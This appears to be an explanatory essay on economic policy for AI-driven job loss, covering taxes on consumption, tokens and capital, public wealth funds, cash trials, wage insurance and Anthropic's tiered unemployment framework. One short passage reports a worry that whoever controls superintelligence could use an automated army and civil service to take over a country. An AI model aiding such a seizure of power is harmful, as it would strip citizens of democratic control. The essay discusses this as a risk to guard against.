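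It also leaves the reward for saving unchanged. If $100 grows to $105 in a year, a saver facing the 25% tax can buy $80 worth of goods now or $84 worth next year, which is still 5% more. A 40% tax on investment income would cut the gain from $5 to $3, so some people would invest less and companies would build fewer machines.

Whether a consumption tax leaves the poor worse off depends on what the government does with the money. These taxes have a bad reputation because the poor spend most of what they earn. But suppose the government charges 25% and gives everyone $10,000 a year. A person who spends $20,000 before tax pays $5,000 in tax and comes out $5,000 ahead, while a person who spends $1 million pays $250,000 and gets the same $10,000 back.

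A bigger problem for consumption taxes is that some people spend very little compared with what they own. Trammell and Patel expect the heaviest savers to end up with almost everything. A family that reinvested nearly all its profits would pay little consumption tax for generations, while its economic and political power kept growing. Korinek and Lockwood accept that taxing capital income can play a supporting role when inequality is high and consumption taxes are hard to collect.

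Governments could also tax *rents*, the part of a return above what was needed to attract the investment. If a company would have built a data center for an 8% return but earns 30% because it has no competitors, the government could tax away much of the extra 22 points without preventing the investment. In practice, rents are hard to recognize because a high return may only compensate for risk. An investor who loses everything on nine of ten start-ups needs an enormous return on the tenth. Land is easier to tax because nobody can move it abroad or make less of it, but only about 5% of the world's income comes from natural resources.

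In the second stage, a consumption tax would miss much of the economy. For example, a company run by AI could spend all its income on chips and robots, leaving no human consumption to tax. Korinek and Lockwood compare taxing such a company to harvesting a forest, where cutting more wood now leaves fewer trees to grow. In their simplest model, the best yearly tax on AI capital equals the rate at which people discount the future, often estimated at about 4%. If AI systems held $100 trillion in capital and actually paid the tax, people would receive $4 trillion in the first year and leave the rest to grow.

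### Taxing tokens

*Token Taxes* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) proposes a surcharge on the use of AI models, collected when a company sells the service. A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word, and AI companies commonly charge by the number of tokens a model reads and writes.

During the first stage, Korinek and Lockwood would apply such a tax only to households. If a bakery paid it on bookkeeping software, it might go back to a slower method to avoid the tax. Taxing chips or robots would similarly discourage useful investment, so Korinek and Lockwood would keep those taxes mainly for the second stage.

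A tax on AI that exempted businesses would raise little at first. If 100 million Americans paid $20 a month for a chatbot, a 10% tax would raise $2.4 billion a year, or about $7 per resident. It could raise far more if households later spent much of their income on AI doctors, AI tutors and robots.

### Why a tax on AI profits may come too late

Jackson and Kanik (2026) find in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* that taxing AI companies, as many people would prefer, might not raise enough money in the early years, when displaced workers first need help.

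Their model includes workers who compete with AI, such as routine coders and translators, and workers who help build it, such as machine learning engineers. As AI improves, its price falls, and the competing workers' wages fall with it. The builders' wages rise faster than the economy grows. The table applies their formulas to a simple case with equal numbers of each kind of worker and competing AI companies. Wages start at 100, and AI productivity is 1 when companies start using AI.

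| AI productivity | Competing worker's wage | AI builder's wage | Tax on builders that restores the competing worker's old income | Tax on builders that gives both the same income |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | 50 | 200 | 25% | 38% |
| 9 | 33 | 300 | 22% | 44% |
| 25 | 20 | 500 | 16% | 48% |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 9% | about 50% |

A government that promised only to keep workers from becoming poorer could cut its tax rate once AI is very productive, because the builders' gains would be large enough for a lower rate to cover the compensation. If it promised workers an equal share of the gains, it would have to keep raising the rate, because the gap in wages keeps widening.

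When a single company makes all the AI, a tax on its profits can't fully cover workers' lost wages until the AI is productive enough. At a productivity of 2, the company earns a profit of 6 for each competing worker, who has lost 16 in wages. At 4, the profit is 24 and the loss is 31. The two are equal at about 5.9, and at 10 the profit of 65 more than covers the loss of 48. Profits start out smaller than the losses because cheaper AI immediately lowers the pay of every competing worker, while the company at first sells only a little AI at a small margin.

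During those early years, a government would have to tax somebody else as well. In the model, a tax on the builders' wages is always enough by itself. Jackson and Kanik say this should also apply to the owners of other things AI needs, such as specialized chips, energy and land, if those are scarce.

The model makes taxation look easier than it is. It assumes that nobody works less because of a tax on wages, and it ignores that engineers might move abroad. It also assumes that a 100% profit tax would cure monopoly because a company allowed to keep no profit would choose to produce as much as a competitive industry, but a real company might stop trying. The finding about timing doesn't depend on this last assumption, and it suggests that governments shouldn't count on AI profits to pay for the first wave of displacement.

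### What still works when AI does everything

Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, compare how the main schemes would affect inequality in the long run. They consider an economy where AI remains a tool, one where it does some essential tasks by itself, and one where it does all of them.

If AI remains a tool, inequality rises for a while and then falls back toward its old level, because human work is still scarce. The same happens if AI takes over only some essential tasks, although the rise may last longer. If AI does everything, nearly all income eventually goes to the owners of physical capital, such as chips and robots.

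The ranking of policies turns out to be the same in all three cases:

| Policy | Long-run effect on who owns capital | Long-run effect on income inequality |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Universal basic capital | More equal | Lower |
| Tax on capital or computing, paid out as UBI | None | Lower |
| Permits for chips and robots, paid out as UBI | None | Lower |
| Tax on energy, land or consumption, paid out as UBI | None | Somewhat lower |
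| Token tax, paid out as UBI | None | None |

Growiec and colleagues predict that a token tax would raise little money in the long run, because they expect AI software to become so plentiful that it earns almost nothing, while the chips and robots that run it stay scarce. In the short run, they think a token tax might reduce inequality even more than a capital tax, since so few people own the leading AI companies. The long-run result assumes that the price of software falls as it becomes abundant. A company with no serious competitors could keep the price up, and a token tax would then still raise money.

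Under a plan by the AI Futures Project, countries would cap the number of robots and AI chips, sell tradable permits to build them, and pay out the revenue as a "Citizen's Dividend". Companies would pay before building the machines, which would make the charge harder to avoid than a tax on later profits.

Basic capital has two advantages over taxing capital owners to fund a basic income. It grows automatically with the companies, whereas a basic income needs a rule that raises it. It also avoids leaving the capital with owners who have a strong incentive to hide it, move it abroad or lobby for smaller payments. But Growiec and colleagues warn that basic capital stops working if people can sell their holdings.

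In the earlier illustration, the poorer half's share of total income fell from 15.8% to about 3.2% when the labor share dropped from 60% to 5%. To help gauge how large the equal share would have to be, the next table shows what would happen if some of the country's capital income were also split equally among everyone.

| Part of all capital income shared equally | Poorer half's share of total income at a 5% labor share |
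| --- | --- |
| 0% | 3% |
| 5% | 5% |
| 10% | 8% |
| 28% | 16% |
| 50% | 26% |

About 28% of capital income would therefore be enough to keep the poorer half's share where it is today. That is a very large transfer, but far from abolishing private ownership. A public fund that owned 28% of the country's capital would have the same effect as an unavoidable 28% tax on capital income, as long as neither discouraged investment.

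A country that imports its AI has a harder time sharing the gains, because much of the capital income goes to foreigners before the government can share it. Growiec and colleagues mention a proposal to base each company's contribution on its sales in a country instead of where it has its headquarters. If an American company made 2% of its sales in the Philippines, Filipinos could claim 2% of its contribution. This would help meet the requirement to include other countries, though people in places too poor to buy much AI would still receive very little.

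### Support that grows as wages fall

*Economic Policy for AGI* (Jacobs and Imas, 2026) judges policies on more than inequality. It scores eleven policies on how much democratic power people would have, how well they would live, whether the policy would work in different futures, and whether a government could introduce it. Some policies are much more feasible than others, and a policy can score well on one criterion and badly on another. For example, a citizen's kill switch would give people a great deal of power, but few governments would agree to it.

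A separate Google DeepMind paper with the same title, *Economic Policy for AGI*, assesses 24 labor, welfare and tax policies for scenarios ranging from mild disruption to an economy without work. It recommends introducing, in phases, support built around a negative income tax, alongside targeted industrial policy. The assessment used an automated system of several agents, so it is closer to structured expert opinion than to evidence from countries that have tried these policies.

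A negative income tax pays people whose income is low and withdraws the money gradually as they earn more. Suppose it guarantees $20,000 a year and takes back 50 cents for each dollar earned:

| Earnings | Payment | Total income |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $0 | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| $10,000 | $15,000 | $25,000 |
| $30,000 | $5,000 | $35,000 |
| $40,000 | $0 | $40,000 |

The scheme suits an uncertain future because it adjusts automatically. While most people have jobs, it costs much less than giving everybody $20,000. If wages collapsed, it would become close to a basic income. A graduate who never found a first job would qualify without having to prove that AI was the reason.

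One weakness is that tax offices often learn what people earned only after the year has ended, which is too late for somebody who can't pay next month's rent. The government would need monthly income records to get help to people within weeks. Another weakness is that workers in the example lose half of every extra dollar they earn, before any other taxes, which gives them less reason to take a low-paid job. This would matter less if there were hardly any jobs available.

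### What a cash trial can show

OpenResearch, a nonprofit that OpenAI's Sam Altman helped fund, ran one of the largest American tests of regular cash payments. It gave 1,000 low-income people in Texas and Illinois $1,000 a month for three years from late 2020. A comparison group of 2,000 people received $50 a month.

In the first results, published in 2024, people who received $1,000 a month worked about 1.3 hours less per week than the comparison group and were about two percentage points less likely to be in the labor force. Their yearly income apart from the payments was about $1,500 lower, so the $12,000 they received each year left them roughly $10,500 better off. They used most of the extra time for leisure and did not find better jobs. Their stress fell and their mental health improved in the first year, but these gains did not last.

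These results are less exciting than supporters of basic income had hoped, but they don't suggest that people stop working when they get cash. Other trials have generally had similar results. Growiec and colleagues report that experiments have mostly found small effects on work and positive effects on well-being and financial security. No country has yet introduced a permanent universal basic income.

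A trial can't show what would happen if everybody received the money. A thousand people spread across two states have no effect on rents, but if every tenant in a city had an extra $1,000 a month, landlords could charge more. If millions of people worked an hour less, employers might raise wages to attract them, or buy more AI. The participants also knew that the payments would end after three years, so quitting a career would have been risky.

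Nobody in the trial paid higher taxes to fund it, either. Giving $12,000 a year to all 340 million or so Americans would cost about $4 trillion annually. The taxes needed for that could have a larger effect on work and investment than the payments did.

The participants also lived in a society where most adults had jobs. The trial shows how people behave when they receive cash and can still work, whereas the worry about AGI is that people might have to rely on cash because they can't find work. And three years of payments from a charity could not test whether a government would keep paying people it no longer needed.

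### The ownership proposals of 2026

In 2026, AI companies themselves made several proposals for sharing the ownership of AI. OpenAI has proposed a public wealth fund, which would fall in the middle of Trammell and Ho's scale. Jackson and Kanik note that it has also called for taxing capital more, including large capital gains and corporate income.

In October, Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) announced a fund that would hold 5% of the company's shares, if stockholders approve. The board may add another 2% each time the company's value rises by 50% above a fixed baseline. If Anthropic were worth $1 trillion at the baseline, the fund would start with $50 billion in shares. If the company's value then rose to $1.5 trillion and the board agreed to the increase, the fund would hold 7%, or $105 billion, more than double its starting value.

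The Business Journal's *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund* (2026) reports that the fund will support nonprofits, communities and research on AI's economic impact. Anthropic says it might also pay particular groups of people directly, and it has ruled out using the shares for lobbying or political donations. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic separately pledges $350 million, including $200 million for large trials of promising economic policies.

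The fund holds shares, but it is closest to philanthropy on Trammell and Ho's scale. It is a company that Anthropic wholly owns, so citizens get no shares, no vote and no legal right to a payment. It would also be small for a whole country. If it paid out 5% of $105 billion each year, each American would get about $15 a year. It could still do a lot of good for a smaller group, such as displaced workers in a few badly affected towns.

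Senator Bernie Sanders's bill would address ownership by law. A law's main advantage over a company's promise is that the company can't withdraw it, although a later Congress could repeal it.

*The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* argues that redistribution offered by AI companies cannot work, because people usually win a new social contract by forcing the powerful to accept it. The history of voting rights partly supports this. The offers could still help, though. A company that has publicly endorsed a wealth fund will find it more awkward to lobby against one, and workers who still have bargaining power could use it to turn the offer into law. The essay also objects that nobody yet knows what an economy with AGI would look like. This uncertainty is a stronger argument against a detailed plan for payments than against owning shares, whose value adjusts to whatever happens.

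### What fund could replace a wage?

A national fund with $7 trillion in shares, several times the size of Norway's, would distribute $350 billion a year if it paid out 5%, or about $1,000 for each American. At 3%, about what Norway allows itself to spend from its fund, the payment would be roughly $600.

A thousand dollars a year per person would help a poor family of four, which would get $4,000. But it is only about 2% of a typical American wage of around $50,000. To pay $50,000 to each of about 160 million workers, the fund would have to distribute $8 trillion a year. At a 5% payout, it would need $160 trillion, close to the total wealth of all American households today.

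No government could buy or confiscate that much, so the fund would have to grow to about 23 times its starting size of $7 trillion. If it earned 5% a year and paid nothing out, this would take 64 years. If full automation brought returns of 20% a year and the fund paid out 5%, it would take about 22 years. By then, goods might be cheap enough for a family to live well on less than $50,000.

A fund is therefore a poor answer to sudden job losses unless it is already large when they begin. It makes more sense as a long-term claim on AI's profits, with taxes paying for most of the support until the fund has grown. Korinek and Lockwood take roughly this view. They list wealth funds, basic capital and *windfall clauses* (promises by companies to share exceptionally high profits) among the measures to introduce before labor loses its value.

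### Objections to a public stake

One objection to buying AI shares is that nobody knows what the companies are worth. If the government spent $1 trillion of tax money on the shares just before a crash, the public would lose money because other investors had overpriced them. The government could avoid guessing the price by requiring companies to contribute shares instead. A company with 950 million shares could issue 50 million new ones to the fund, which would then own 5% of the company whatever the shares were worth. Existing owners would bear the cost and would probably challenge the requirement in court. Korinek and Lockwood also warn that a one-time levy on existing capital does little harm only if investors don't expect another, and the first levy might lead them to expect one.

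A fund can value its shares correctly and still have no cash to pay out. Fast-growing companies often reinvest everything and pay no dividends, so a fund that promised to pay out 5% of its value each year would have to sell shares. If the share price didn't rise, about half the fund would be gone after 14 years.

Another objection is that the fund would tie people's income to a single risky industry. Korinek and Lockwood reply that the shares partly insure people against losing their wages to AI. The shares become valuable if AI replaces most workers, and if AI disappoints, they earn little but people still have their wages. That works only if the fund owns the companies that succeed. A fund that held only today's American AI developers could lose most of its value if a Chinese competitor or a new start-up built the AI that took people's jobs. Owning a broad mix of companies around the world,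 including chipmakers and ordinary businesses that profit from using AI, would be safer. The fund could also base payments on its average value over five years. If the fund lost half its value in one year, a $1,000 payment would then fall to $900 at first, not $500.

The hardest objection is that the state would own part of the companies it regulates. Suppose a safety rule delayed a powerful new model and AI shares fell by 10%. Everyone's $1,000 payment would eventually shrink by $100, and voters might blame the regulator. A government could also favor the companies it partly owned over new competitors.

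But governments already have this conflict of interest. The United States taxes corporate profits at 21%, so it gains more from an extra dollar of taxable profit than an owner of 5% of the shares would. Basic capital wouldn't remove the conflict either, because citizens who owned the shares themselves would still vote. Public ownership adds to the conflict by giving everybody a payment they can see shrink when profits fall.

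A country could reduce the problem by putting the fund under independent managers, keeping them separate from the safety regulator, and holding shares without voting rights. But without voting rights, the fund would have no say in what the companies do, and having a say was one reason to prefer a fund to a basic income.

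## Should institutions be prepared in advance?

Some institutions should be prepared in advance, because a few of the most useful measures take so long to build that a government can't wait until jobs have disappeared to start them. Other decisions, such as the size of a future basic income, are better made once people know what wages and prices look like. For much of the rest, some economists suggest passing laws now that take effect only if conditions get bad enough, but such laws can easily miss the harm they are meant to address.

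### What takes years to build

Investment accounts need time to grow. Under a 2025 law, the American government gives many newborns $1,000 in an investment account. At 5% a year, that would grow to about $2,400 by the time the child turned 18, but an adult who got the same $1,000 and lost a job three years later would have less than $1,200. AI Frontiers' *A Roadmap for the Upcoming Labor Transition* (2026) reports that the economists David Autor and Neil Thompson want to start experimenting with universal basic capital now, because even an ambitious scheme would need several decades to spread ownership widely.

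Payment systems are also slow to build. Many American states entered the pandemic with outdated computer systems for unemployment insurance. Anthropic notes that these systems couldn't handle the number of claims, and that states took months to carry out emergency extensions and made billions of dollars in improper payments. A state can't replace such a system in the month that a million people apply. Many other countries would start with less, since only 52% of the world's population has any social protection.

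Money that arrives late also can't undo all the damage. One study found that men who lost a job they had held for many years were much more likely to die in the following year than similar men who kept theirs, and some of the extra risk remained two decades later.

The economist Robin Hanson argues on Overcoming Bias that people should insure themselves against machines suddenly taking most jobs, instead of hoping for charity, because most people own little besides their ability to earn wages. Insurance is cheap only while the disaster looks unlikely. If the chance is 10%, a $100 premium can buy a payout of about $1,000, ignoring the insurer's costs. If the chance is 80%, the same premium buys only $125. The insurer would need investments that held their value after the disaster, such as shares in companies that own the machines.

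### A century of decisions in ten years

Even a government that could build institutions quickly might not have time to think them through. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that AI could produce a century of technological progress in less than a decade. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year. They estimate that the total mental work done by AI is growing more than 500 times as fast as the total done by people. This growth adds little to research while AI's total is small, but research as a whole would speed up enormously once AI's total rivals the human total.

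They illustrate the result by compressing the years from 1925 to 2025 into a single decade. The Manhattan Project starts in October 1926, and the atomic bomb falls on Hiroshima three months later. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that a decision made within 24 hours would probably have been quite different and much riskier.

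People would not think any faster in such a decade, and many institutions keep fixed schedules. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare the experience to living through the last century while awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day. They mention that American regulators met to consider the first COVID vaccine almost a month after the trial results came out, possibly because the law required at least 15 days' notice of the meeting.

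The prediction of a century's progress in a decade is open to doubt. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect slower progress in fields that need expensive experiments, and the spread of AI through ordinary workplaces may depend on permissions that more research can't speed up. But the case for acting early doesn't depend on progress being that fast. Social Security began paying regular monthly pensions five years after it became law. If large job losses could begin about three years after the first clear warning, a reform that slow would come too late.

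### Which problems can be left for later

Some people who expect superintelligence, AI far more capable than any person, think most preparation is unnecessary. If the AI is aligned, so that it reliably does what people want, they expect it to solve the remaining problems better than people could. For example, it might quickly design a fairer tax system.

MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that some problems can be left for future AI to solve, but others cannot. A problem cannot wait if it arrives before the AI that is supposed to solve it, or if the chance to solve it disappears early. That chance may disappear because the solution takes a long time, because the first decisions set precedents, or because people will agree to a fair rule only while they don't know who will benefit from it. They also think people can act now to improve the help they get from AI later, for example by making sure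 that more than a few people have access to the best AI.

Applied to the measures a government might take for people who lose their income, the test gives mixed results:

| Task | Can it wait? | Why |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Repairing unemployment insurance | No | Large job losses could come before superintelligence |
| Starting an ownership fund | No | It needs decades to grow |
| Agreeing how countries will share the gains | No | It is easier while nobody knows who will be ahead |
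| Deciding whether AI systems may own property | Probably not | Early laws and court rulings could be hard to reverse |
| Setting the amount of a basic income | Yes | It depends on future prices, and a government can change it every year |
| Designing taxes for an economy run mostly by AI | Mostly | Better advice may come, as long as the state can still tax the owners |

An AI adviser can tell a government which tax would work best, but the last row also depends on powerful owners accepting that tax, and they could easily refuse. MacAskill and Moorhouse worry that whoever controls superintelligence could use an automated army and civil service to take over a country. They therefore want governments to spread data centers and chip production across several democratic countries before such a takeover becomes possible.

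### Is reform easier before the crisis?

Early reform might be easier because workers can still strike and AI fortunes are still fairly small, as Sterri's transition paradox implies.

In Cold Takes' *Transformative AI issues (not just misalignment)*, Holden Karnofsky is not convinced that countries should create new safety nets, such as a basic income, before AI causes lasting unemployment. He doubts that unemployment will be such a large problem, and sees no clear reason why voters would accept the change more readily today than when millions of people were out of work. More broadly, he fears that it is very hard to design and pass policies now that will still improve things after the world has changed radically.

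Karnofsky thinks preparation can be useful but is unsure which preparations will last. The essay rejects the view that AI will merely bring the same future sooner and that nobody therefore needs to prepare for anything in particular.

History gives the doubt about timing some support. Congress passed Social Security in 1935, when voters could see mass unemployment around them, and it would probably have refused in 1928. But in 1935 the country still expected to need the unemployed to work again. If AI ended that expectation, voters might want reform more than ever but have less power to get it. Reform might still be possible for years after the first large job losses, as long as soldiers, judges and officials were human. It is hard to say more because no country has been through this.

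Trade Adjustment Assistance supports the doubt about design. Leibenluft points out that its founders anticipated job losses from trade, yet the program still failed to reach many of the people affected. Solon and Gramm of the Hudson Institute go further, arguing that past efforts to move people into new jobs did little for them and raised costs for everyone else. Their claim is too sweeping, because some studies have found long-run gains from retraining. The program also required proof that imports had caused people's job losses, which would have been a bad rule whenever it was adopted. Because the program started early, Congress had 40 years to correct the rule before Chinese imports surged, but it never properly did.

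Preparing for a crisis that never comes is also a mistake, and how much it costs depends on what the government buys. Suppose new computer systems for paying benefits cost $20 billion and would prevent $400 billion of harm in a sudden transition. They are worth buying if the chance of such a transition is above 5%, even if they are useless otherwise. A wage subsidy costing $300 billion a year would be worth it only if a sudden transition were much more likely. Karnofsky's objection is therefore much stronger against expensive, detailed programs than against computer systems, which a government could use for almost any kind of payment.

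### Four futures for the federal budget

A government that waits may be counting on growth to pay for help later. *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) calculates how four possible futures would affect the American federal budget if Congress changed nothing. It starts from the official projection, in which federal debt rises over 30 years from 101% of yearly output (GDP) in 2026 to 175%.

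| Scenario | Extra productivity growth a year | Effect on jobs | Who gets the extra income | GDP after 30 years, compared with the projection | Debt after 30 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone gains | 0.5 points | None | Everyone, in proportion | 16% higher | 136% of GDP |
| Inequality rises | 0.5 points | None | The richest fifth | 16% higher | 126% |
| Jobs disappear and new ones appear | 0.5 points | Unemployment up 1 point, labor force participation down 1 point | The richest fifth | 16% higher | about 126% |
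| Capital wins | 1 point | Unemployment up 2 points, participation down 4 points | Owners of capital in the richest fifth | 35% higher | 126% |

Debt is higher than today in all four scenarios. When the gains go mainly to capital, the boost to productivity is twice as large as when inequality merely rises, yet debt is the same because the United States taxes income from capital lightly. Dynan and colleagues put the tax rate on the new capital income at about 15%, compared with an average of 25.9% on all income of the richest fifth. If that group received the extra money as the usual mix of wages and profits, debt would fall to 81% of GDP, well below today's level.

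Even the smaller improvement may not fully materialize. When everyone gains, debt is 39 points lower than projected, and 30 of those points come from federal spending that grows more slowly than the economy. For example, retirees' pensions rise with prices, so they would fall further and further behind wages. Congress has usually raised spending to prevent that kind of gap, and if it did so again, much of the saving would disappear.

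Even if the economy grew by a third, growth alone would therefore leave a government with less money for displaced workers than one might expect. The government would first have to raise taxes on capital, just as the owners of capital were becoming richer and more influential. Dynan and colleagues warn that waiting for proof that the gains had gone to capital might rule out some policies.

They look for policies that would be useful in several of the scenarios, but don't say how likely each scenario is. They give two examples: a small, modernized version of Trade Adjustment Assistance, and modest purchases of shares through a public wealth fund. A government could expand either one quickly if things got worse. They think the cost of being wrong might be low, because technology and trade will keep displacing some workers anyway, but they don't estimate it.

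The two examples complement each other. Adjustment help is most useful when new jobs appear and people need a way to reach them. It would achieve little if jobs disappeared for good and income shifted from workers to the owners of capital, which is when shares would help most.

### Deciding now and starting later

A government can also pass a law now that contains a *trigger*, a rule that starts a policy automatically when some measure passes a threshold. Dynan and colleagues suggest starting adjustment assistance if unemployment stays above a set level, or buying stock if capital's share of national income rises too far.

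Policies with triggers, which take effect only if a set condition is met, address some of the objections from both sides. People who doubt that AI will cause mass unemployment can readily vote for one, since they expect it never to take effect. People who fear a crisis get a commitment while workers still have bargaining power. An essay in Gulf Times uses this logic to propose "inequality insurance", which would write into the tax system higher taxes on the richest 1% that apply if inequality spikes. It argues that most people would agree that those taxes should be higher in that case.

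Some proposals adjust continuously instead of switching on at a threshold. An op-ed in The American Prospect proposes taxing AI companies to fund job creation, and changing the tax rate whenever necessary to keep AI from raising unemployment. It cites an American telephone fee that changes every quarter to raise enough money to subsidize service for poor households. The telephone fee is easier to set, because the cost of the subsidy is known in advance, whereas nobody knows how large an AI tax would have to be to replace a given number of jobs.

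LawAI, a group that studies the law of AI, recommends a broader version of this approach called "radical optionality". Governments would avoid heavy regulation for now, but quickly build the institutions, sources of information and legal powers they might need. This suits uncertainty well, but it asks voters to trust officials with powers that have no immediate use, and a future government could use those powers for something else.

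### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic's Economic Policy Framework, published in June 2026, is the most detailed plan of this kind from an AI company. It matches policies for the United States to three levels of unemployment. Whatever the level, Anthropic also wants better statistics on AI and jobs, a small government unit to watch for early signs of disruption, and modern systems for paying benefits.

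The first tier is for unemployment of about 5%, when the overall figures look normal but people may be losing particular jobs faster than they can adapt. Anthropic would make the investment accounts for newborns permanent and extend them to young adults, then to workers in exposed occupations, and eventually to everyone of working age. People could withdraw money for retraining or moving house. The accounts can now hold only index funds, and Anthropic would let them hold shares in AI companies too. It admits that the accounts won't cushion anyone who loses a job soon. It puts them in the first tier because they have to start before the disruption is visible.

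The same tier includes wage insurance, training grants, better job-matching services, tax credits for companies that move workers into new roles instead of dismissing them, and easier entry into licensed occupations. About 24% of American workers have a license or certificate. A bookkeeper who wants to become a dental assistant may have to spend months meeting requirements that differ by state.

The second tier, at about 10% unemployment, mostly provides income support. Unemployment benefits would automatically last longer in every state, and workers in the hardest-hit industries would get extra support. People who had used up their benefits would get monthly payments for basic needs, as would people who had never found a first job after a documented period of searching. Payments would be higher for those who took jobs in fields short of workers, such as health care, teaching and child care.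 Anthropic would also support rules to slow displacement once unemployment reached this level.

The third tier begins when unemployment exceeds its historical peaks, roughly a quarter of the workforce in the United States. Benefits would last longer still and gradually move toward the same amount for everyone. Anthropic argues that after several years it is hard to justify paying a former lawyer more than a former cashier. Governments would also spend much more on work such as teaching and care, to fill shortages and to keep paid jobs available for people who want them.

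The plan is much vaguer about where new money would come from. Anthropic lists higher taxes on capital gains, consumption taxes and levies on AI use as possible sources, and basic income, wealth funds and shares for workers as possible ways to pay it out. It says it is willing to pay its fair share but is "not yet ready to advocate specific policies" for this tier.

That is honest, but it leaves the plan least detailed where people would need it most. By the time unemployment passes 25%, workers may have lost much of their bargaining power, which would make it a bad time to start choosing a tax. Anthropic based its recommendations on AI that exists now or will arrive within about a year, so they are not really a plan for AGI. It also accepts that AI progress may make some of them outdated before any government can put them into practice.

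A more immediate problem is that young people who can't find a first job would get monthly payments only in the second tier. The best evidence of harm from AI so far is for this group, and unemployment is at 4%.

Measures that help in one tier can also do harm in another. Tax credits for keeping workers make sense if the disruption is short, but if most work is disappearing for good, they tie people's income even more closely to jobs that won't last. Anthropic expects to phase out some of the earlier measures in that case, which would mean taking a subsidy away from companies that had come to rely on it.

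### Does unemployment insurance work?

Every tier depends on unemployment insurance to some extent. American states generally pay laid-off workers about half their former wage, up to a limit, for 26 weeks. Martha Gimbel, in The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI*, favors building on unemployment insurance instead of creating a new program, because it already exists and workers don't have to prove that AI took their jobs. A reader objected that the essay doesn't cover what to do if AI eventually replaces all human labor.

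Unemployment benefits may make people slower to find work, since people search harder when their benefits are about to run out. But Anthropic cites research showing that longer benefits during the Great Recession and the pandemic did little to discourage people from looking, and helped families keep up essential spending. These findings are consistent if jobs are scarce. When 50 people apply for one opening, a person who tries harder mostly takes it from somebody else, so encouraging everyone to try harder creates few extra jobs. One calculation that Dynan and colleagues mention also found that benefits should replace more of the lost wage when jobs are hard to find.

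A larger weakness is that many people get no unemployment benefits. Equitable Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era* explains that eligible workers often don't apply because the rules confuse them or the application is too complicated. People in gig work often don't qualify. And 26 weeks of benefits may be too short for somebody who has to train for a new occupation because their old one is shrinking.

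### Does wage insurance work?

Trade Adjustment Assistance offered wage insurance to workers aged 50 and over who lost a job and took a lower-paid one. The government paid half the difference between the old and new wages for up to two years, so a worker who went from $60,000 to $45,000 would receive $7,500 a year. Workers got the money only if they had a new job, which rewarded them for going back to work.

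Hyman, Kovak and Leive compared American workers just old enough to qualify with slightly younger ones and found that the offer substantially increased employment and earnings in the short run. AI Frontiers reports that it raised the chance of having a job by 8–17%. The program also largely paid for itself, because people who returned to work sooner stopped collecting unemployment benefits and started paying taxes. An earlier study found no notable difference in long-run earnings. This suggests that little damage results from people settling for bad jobs and staying in them, a common fear, but also that the lasting benefit may be small.

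Canada and Germany had less success with wage insurance. In the 1990s, a randomized Canadian trial offered displaced workers 75% of any drop in pay for up to two years if they found a full-time job within about six months. The offer had only a small effect on how many found one. Germany introduced a scheme for older workers in 2003, but few people used it, and evaluators found no clear effect on employment. AI Frontiers groups Germany's better-known success, *Kurzarbeit*, with wage insurance, but *Kurzarbeit* replaces part of the pay that workers lose when their employers cut their hours, so that they keep the same job.

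One likely reason for the disappointing results is that some people didn't know about the offer or couldn't find any job in time. It is hard to tell whether the American program succeeded because it was better designed or because its participants were over 50 and had lost their jobs to imports. A younger programmer might respond differently to the same offer.

Other proposals would insure workers specifically against disruption from AI. AI Frontiers' *We Need a New Kind of Insurance for AI Job Loss* recommends "AI Displacement Insurance", which would combine income support with retraining. In October 2026, Litan argued in *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era* that the country could afford to insure workers against the transition.

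Whether such insurance is affordable depends mainly on how many people claim it. If the worker with the $15,000 pay cut were typical, each claim would cost $15,000 over two years. One million new claims a year would then cost $15 billion annually, and three million would cost $45 billion, before any savings on unemployment benefits. Anthropic's *Preparing for AI's economic impact* (2025) describes a proposal by Suchet Mittal and Sam Manning for an adjustment assistance program that would start at about $700 million a year and grow with displacement. That $700 million would cover about 47,000 new claims a year if all of it went to this kind of wage insurance.

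No version of wage insurance helps people who can't find another job. It suits a future in which new jobs replace old ones, but would pay out less and less if work became scarce.

### How a trigger can fail

A trigger based on unemployment can miss people who have given up looking for work. In the scenario where capital wins, unemployment rises by two points while labor force participation, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, falls by four. Here is what that would mean for a town of 1,000 adults if participation started at 62%:

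| | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Have a job | 595 | 545 |
| Unemployed and looking | 25 | 35 |
| In the labor force | 620 | 580 |
| Unemployment rate | 4% | 6% |

The town has lost 50 jobs, but the unemployment rate is only 6%, far below Anthropic's second tier. If the 40 people who left the labor force had kept looking, the rate would be 12%.

Anthropic would also track labor force participation, wages and labor's share of income, but it sets thresholds only for unemployment. A trigger based on the share of people aged 25 to 54 who have a job would detect the loss in this example. It would still miss graduates in their early twenties and people who kept their jobs at much lower pay. Using several measures, any one of which could start the policy, would miss fewer people but cause more false alarms.

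Some indicators also change too late to serve as a warning, as wages would in Korinek and Suh's model. The United States has had automatic extensions of unemployment benefits since 1970, but Anthropic notes that they can start late and unevenly across states. Congress has repeatedly had to pass emergency extensions as well.

False alarms are just as easy to imagine. American unemployment reached 10% in October 2009 and almost 15% in April 2020, neither time because of AI. Longer unemployment benefits were a good response to both recessions, but limits on automation would have made little sense. It may not even be possible to separate job losses caused by AI from those caused by a recession, because companies tend to automate when business is bad. AI Frontiers cites research suggesting that up to 90% of the jobs lost to automation disappear in the first year of a recession.

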